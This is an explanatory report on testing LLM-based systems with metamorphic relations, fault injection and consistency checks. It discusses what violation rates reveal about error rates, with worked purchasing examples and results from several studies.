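Locating a fault requires records that can be matched between runs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that adds such records to an existing system using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It records each message's identifier, sender and receiver, along with a short code calculated from the message's content, so the tester can quickly see which messages are exactly the same in both runs.

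The tool can also inject faults at the points it records. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make an agent's tool time out or return malformed data, and simulate an overloaded model. It marks each injected fault in the trace to distinguish it from natural faults.

The researchers tested a one-second delay on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. In a simple system with a planner and a coder, delaying the message between them added an average of 1.3 seconds to the total time. In ChatDev, a larger team of software agents, the same kind of delay added an average of 59.2 seconds, with a median of 6.6 seconds. The researchers conclude that the delay cascades through later interactions. But a few unusually long runs probably account for much of the average, and some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation, since there was no second set of undelayed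 runs as a control.

Injected faults suggest further relations. A short delay that causes no timeout should not change which supplier wins. If the tool cuts off the reader's table after three offers, the analyst should notice that three are missing and ask for them, and the request must not reach "awaiting approval" based on half the offers.

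## How much does a passed or failed test prove about correctness?

After running its relations on a few hundred purchases, the company knows how often the pipeline violates each relation, but it wants to know how often the pipeline is wrong. A violation rate sets a lower limit on the error rate but no upper limit.

### The lowest possible error rate

If the relation is valid and the comparator makes no mistakes, every violating pair contains at least one wrong output. Let *v* be the share of pairs that violate the relation, *s* the share of wrong source outputs and *t* the share of wrong follow-up outputs. Then

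*v* ≤ *s* + *t*, so (*s* + *t*)/2 ≥ *v*/2

because *s* + *t* counts every pair with one error once and every pair with two errors twice. The average error rate is therefore at least half the violation rate.

The models Cho and colleagues tested violated the relations in 18% of groups on average. If all the groups were pairs and all the violations were real, at least 9% of the outputs would be wrong. But 38% of the violations the researchers reviewed were false alarms. Removing the same share of all violations leaves 11.2% of groups (0.62 × 18%) and lowers the minimum to 5.6%. This correction is rough because the reviewed sample didn't reflect how common each kind of violation was. In fact, 37% of the source answers were wrong, far more than either minimum.

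The limit applies to the average of source and follow-up outputs. If the tester adds typing errors that no real user would make, all the wrong outputs could be follow-up outputs, and the pipeline might still work perfectly in ordinary use. Reversing the six chair offers avoids this problem if offers arrive in random order, because the reversed list is then as typical as the original.

The calculation also assumes that two acceptable outputs never violate the relation. If Alder and Birch are equally good under the purchasing rules, a pipeline that switches between them is inconsistent, but neither recommendation is wrong. The rules must therefore determine a single winner, even if the tester doesn't know who it is.

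Testing more variants can raise the lower limit on the share of wrong outputs. Suppose the tester runs one purchase with the offers in ten different orders, and the pipeline recommends Alder six times and Birch four times. Only one supplier can be right, so at least four of the ten recommendations are wrong. The lower limit can't exceed 50% with pairs, but it can reach 90% with ten variants if every recommendation is different.

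### Wrong systems that pass every test

Satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness, as Zheng and colleagues point out, but rarely sufficient. Consistent errors like those in Cho and colleagues' experiments do not violate any relation, so a pipeline could be wrong about every purchase and still have a violation rate of zero.

A set of relations *R*₁, …, *R*ₘ defines a class of functions:

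*C* = {*g* : *g* satisfies *R*₁, …, *R*ₘ on all inputs}

If the relations are valid, *C* contains the correct function, but it usually contains many wrong ones too. Adding a relation removes any functions that violate it, so *C* either shrinks or stays the same.

For the sine routine from the introduction, every function that is symmetric around π/2 satisfies the relation sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*), including twice the sine and the constant 5. Adding sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) rules out the constant. The values between 0 and π/2 now determine the rest of the function, but only the value at 0 is constrained, so twice the sine still passes. A third relation, sin(3*x*) = 3 sin(*x*) − 4 sin³(*x*), rules out twice the sine, but not sin(5*x*) or a routine that always returns zero.

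Liu and colleagues mention another kind of test that uses inputs with well-known outputs, such as sin(π/2) = 1. This rules out the routine that always returns zero. But sin(5*x*) also equals 1 at π/2, so it passes all four tests. Testing whether the function repeats every 2π wouldn't help either, because that property already follows from the first two relations.

A small version of the chair purchase shows how quickly the class can shrink. Suppose the pipeline can receive any two or three of the offers from Alder, Birch and Cedar, in any order. That makes 12 possible inputs, six with three offers and six with two. A pipeline that always gives the same answer to the same input could respond to these inputs in 3⁶ × 2⁶ = 46,656 ways.

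| Requirement added | Possible pipelines left |
|---|---|
| None | 46,656 |
| The order of the offers doesn't matter | 24 |
| Withdrawing a losing offer doesn't change the winner | 6 |
| A buyer confirms that Alder should win against both others | 2 |
| A buyer confirms that Birch should win against Cedar | 1 |

The two relations eliminate almost all of the possible pipelines. The six that remain correspond to the six possible rankings of the suppliers, and each picks the highest-ranked supplier available. One of them follows the company's rules, but another that ranks the suppliers in exactly the reverse order also satisfies both relations. The tester couldn't tell them apart without a buyer's two answers.

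In practice the class is far larger, because purchases vary in many more ways and the tester tries only some inputs. Directional relations can rule out some wrong rankings without labels. For example, a pipeline that always picks the most expensive offer will switch to another one if the winner's price falls far enough, although a lower price should never make an offer lose.

### How close a few relations came to an oracle

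Liu and colleagues measured how much fault detection testers lose by using metamorphic relations instead of an oracle. They used five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines that solve standard computing problems, such as finding a point's nearest neighbours or multiplying sparse matrices. They created 4,733 copies with one seeded fault each and used the correct programs as the oracle.

Some faults make a program crash, so testers can find them without an oracle or relations. The researchers therefore calculated

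score = (faults found with relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found with the oracle − faults found by crashes)

A score of 0 means the relations were no better than waiting for a crash, and a score of 1 means they were as good as the oracle.

Computer science students with no practical experience in testing wrote the relations. After three hours of training, they had 90 minutes for each program. Together they found 99 different valid relations and 11 invalid ones. On their own, 19 relations scored at least 0.9 and 14 scored below 0.1. The three to six relations mentioned earlier are how many randomly chosen ones it took, on average, to reach 0.9, depending on the program. Each program's full set scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the two methods used partly different inputs. The relations also exposed three faults in the original programs that nobody had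 planted.

The choice of relations also mattered. Four people each grouped the relations they considered similar. In 14 of the 20 combinations of person and program, relations drawn from different groups found significantly more faults than a random selection of the same size, and did so more reliably. This fits the idea of a shrinking class of functions, since a relation similar to an earlier one excludes few others.

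These results are encouraging for conventional programs but probably don't carry over to agents. A small programming error, such as a wrong index, tends to affect different inputs differently, so a relation between them is likely to fail somewhere. An agent that misunderstands a purchasing rule may apply the same misunderstanding to every version of the purchase, so the relation can still hold. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, only about a quarter of the wrong source answers came with a violation. That figure isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues', who counted a fault as found if any of up to 1,000 test runs exposed it.

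### Where researchers can prove what a test will miss

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* goes further than these experiments by proving which errors its tests can and can't find. An optimization model states a planner's options, goal and limits, which a program called a solver uses to find the best plan. Language models can write such models from a plain-English description, but an optimization model that runs without errors may still describe the wrong problem.

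The tests change the numbers in the description and solve the model again. They include these relations:

- More of a resource must never make the best plan worse.
- If every requirement is zero and the plan involves only costs, the lowest cost must be zero.
- Making an activity prohibitively expensive must give the same result as removing it.
- Exchanging all the data of two interchangeable suppliers must not change the lowest cost.

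The main theorem states that if a model uses each number in the role the description gives it, such as a cost or a capacity, it passes every test whose preconditions hold. Failing such a test therefore proves that the model has misused a number or left something out. The proofs rely on established results about how the best plan changes when the data change.

The paper also proves that relations of this kind cannot detect some errors. One is doubling the whole objective, which is harmless because the best plan stays the same. An added constraint also goes undetected if it never affects the result in any tested case, but it could still cause harm in an untested one.

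A wrong factor on a single number can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose a company needs 400 chairs, and Alder and Birch can each supply up to 300, at €100 and €80 a chair. The lowest cost is 300 × €80 + 100 × €100 = €34,000. A faulty model adds 20% tax to Alder's price only and gets €36,000. If the tester raises Alder's price, the cost rises as it should, and no test that changes only one number can expose the error. Exchanging the two suppliers' prices does expose it, because the faulty model's cost rises to €38,800 when it should stay the same.

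The experiments matched these predictions. The researchers started from 326 correct models and created 6,947 faulty ones with one error each. Some tests need a reference version of the model's structure, which a company would not normally have, so they also measured detection without it:

| Seeded error | Detected with the reference structure | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
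| Direction of a constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Constraint added that never matters | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports a main detection rate of 56.1% for five common classes of error. Some classes are detectable only under stated preconditions, and their detection rate was 70.0% when the preconditions held and 23.5% when they didn't. These figures all use the reference structure. Across all seeded errors, the detection rate was 44.5% with that structure and 29.2% without it.

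Some faulty models give the right optimal value by coincidence, so comparing the value with a label can't expose them. The metamorphic tests detected 40.4% of the 1,321 such models. Metamorphic relations also found errors that labels would have missed in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

None of the 326 correct models failed a test. A simpler method, which reports an error when an extreme change barely affects the result, wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. In practice, however, a language model has to work out the role of each number from the description, and it makes mistakes. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated models whose optimal value was right, and only about 23% of the flagged models had a genuine defect. The theorem still holds when the roles are wrong, but the tests apply it to the wrong numbers. A company that applies proven relations to its purchasing pipeline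 would face the same problem wherever a language model has to interpret the rules.

### Does a more consistent system make fewer errors?

A low violation rate doesn't prove that a system is accurate, but it may still be a useful sign. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied tasks where people can't easily supply the right answer, including chess, which the program Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. In each of these cases, at least one rating was badly wrong, although no human could have judged most of the positions directly.

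A very strong system can still be inconsistent in rare cases. Leela became more consistent with more search, but eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison because the right answers eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of related events. If a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a bill a 50% chance of passing if the party wins, it should give a 30% chance to both happening. The researchers compared the results of ten such checks with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

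The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. A value of 1 would mean that less consistent forecasters were always less accurate, in exact proportion.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of both events, as in the example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
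| Same probability after a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave higher correlations for all the checks together, 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the relationship exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But scores on a general knowledge test predicted the forecasters' accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. These figures are uncertain because the study covered only a limited selection of forecasters from 2024.

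The differences between the checks may partly reflect how easy each one is to satisfy. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the checks for opposites and paraphrases. It fails the check for both events happening, because it would have to answer 25% (50% of 50%) to pass. A tester should prefer relations that a strategy this simple would violate.

Later studies found that the link between consistency and accuracy depends on the models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation between consistency under paraphrasing and accuracy of 0.79 for larger models but −0.51 for smaller ones, which often repeated the same wrong answer however the question was worded. In the science tests described earlier, the most stable model had a mediocre score. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation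 on questions designed to provoke common misconceptions.

Accuracy can stay about the same while many answers change, as in the file-format tests described earlier. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy only a little, but in some cases more than 23% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

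*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) gives the clearest warning against trusting a system because its answers are stable. It tested four models that answer questions about microscope slides of human tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The most stable model, SlideChat, was just as accurate when the researchers removed the slide or replaced it with the wrong one, so it apparently relied on the text of the questions and made little use of the image. A paraphrasing test would have favoured SlideChat, but a directional test that swaps in a slide with a different diagnosis and requires a different answer could have exposed the problem.

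Some checks may have become too easy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two of them, including one that tests whether a model gives a bitcoin price above $220,000 no higher a probability than one above $200,000. These were outcomes of the same event, which may have made it easier to keep them consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that even a capable forecaster such as GPT-5.1 still contradicts itself when questions are asked separately.

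### Training or selecting a system to pass

Developers who see a violation will try to remove it by changing the prompt, training the model or choosing another version of the pipeline. After such changes, any remaining violation still proves an error, but a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than before, because the changes may have made the outputs agree without making them right. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it.

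Fluri and colleagues found that getting a model to satisfy one relation can leave it violating others. They told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of serious violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the check for opposites, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the check for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on a check of conditional probabilities.

Paleka and colleagues tried a more systematic method with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model several related questions and adjusted the probabilities to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

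Yuan and colleagues give an example in which removing a contradiction can make one of the forecasts less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. These forecasts contradict each other because every win by at least 5 points is also a win by at least 1. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now wrong. A tester can't tell from the relation alone which forecast to change.

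They compared several remedies on 1,587 questions, starting from GPT-5.1's forecasts with web search. One was to train a smaller model that read the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them. Negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the "at least 1, at least 5" kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
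| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train on known outcomes and consistency | −9.3% | −83% |
| Train on known outcomes without rewarding consistency | −9.7% | −37% |

Asking for consistency produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. The two trained versions were about equally accurate, although one was much more consistent, so the gain in accuracy didn't depend on rewarding consistency. The gain depended strongly on seeing the reasoning, and shrank to 2.7% when the model saw only the questions and probabilities.

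Selecting among finished outputs has similar limits. In the optimization study, a language model wrote eight candidates for each problem. On one benchmark, a majority vote among them gave the right value for 39.3% of problems. First discarding candidates that violated a relation lowered this to 36.4%. A more cautious filter raised it from 39.3% to 41.0%, but that gain could be chance. On another benchmark, the simpler method with many false alarms lowered the vote's accuracy from 43.6% to 29.8%, because it discarded many correct candidates.

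### Limiting the damage

The company can reserve some relations for the final test and keep them secret from the people who tune the pipeline. These should differ in kind from the others, since a pipeline tuned to ignore the order of the offers will probably also pass a test that shuffles them differently. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversarial agent look for checks that the system is likely to fail. A deliberate search can find many more failures than random tests. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times more serious failures when they searched for chess positions this way than when they chose them at random.

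Directional relations, such as withdrawing the winner, will catch a pipeline that ignores the offers. But a pipeline that overvalues short delivery times by the same amount in every purchase can pass these tests by responding in the right direction to every change, and still choose the wrong supplier.

Labels can reveal such consistent errors, and the tester needs surprisingly few if they choose the cases well. Suppose reversing the offers changes the recommendation in 18% of purchases, with no false alarms and only one right supplier in each. For the other 82%, both runs recommend the same supplier, so they are either both right or both wrong. A buyer checks 60 of these at random and finds 6 errors. The average error rate then has two parts:

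- Consistent errors: 10% of 82%, or about 8% of purchases.
- Errors in violating pairs: between 9%, if one output in each pair is wrong, and 18%, if both are.

The pipeline is therefore wrong about 17% to 26% of the time. The share of consistent errors is uncertain because it was estimated from only 60 labels, and allowing for this at 95% confidence widens the range to about 13% to 35%. The relation alone could only have shown that the error rate was at least 9%.

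The buyer should choose a supplier from the original offers without seeing the pipeline's memo, because a well-written memo can make a wrong recommendation look reasonable. The developers must not use these 60 purchases to improve the pipeline. If they do, the buyer has to label a new sample before the company can estimate the error rate again.
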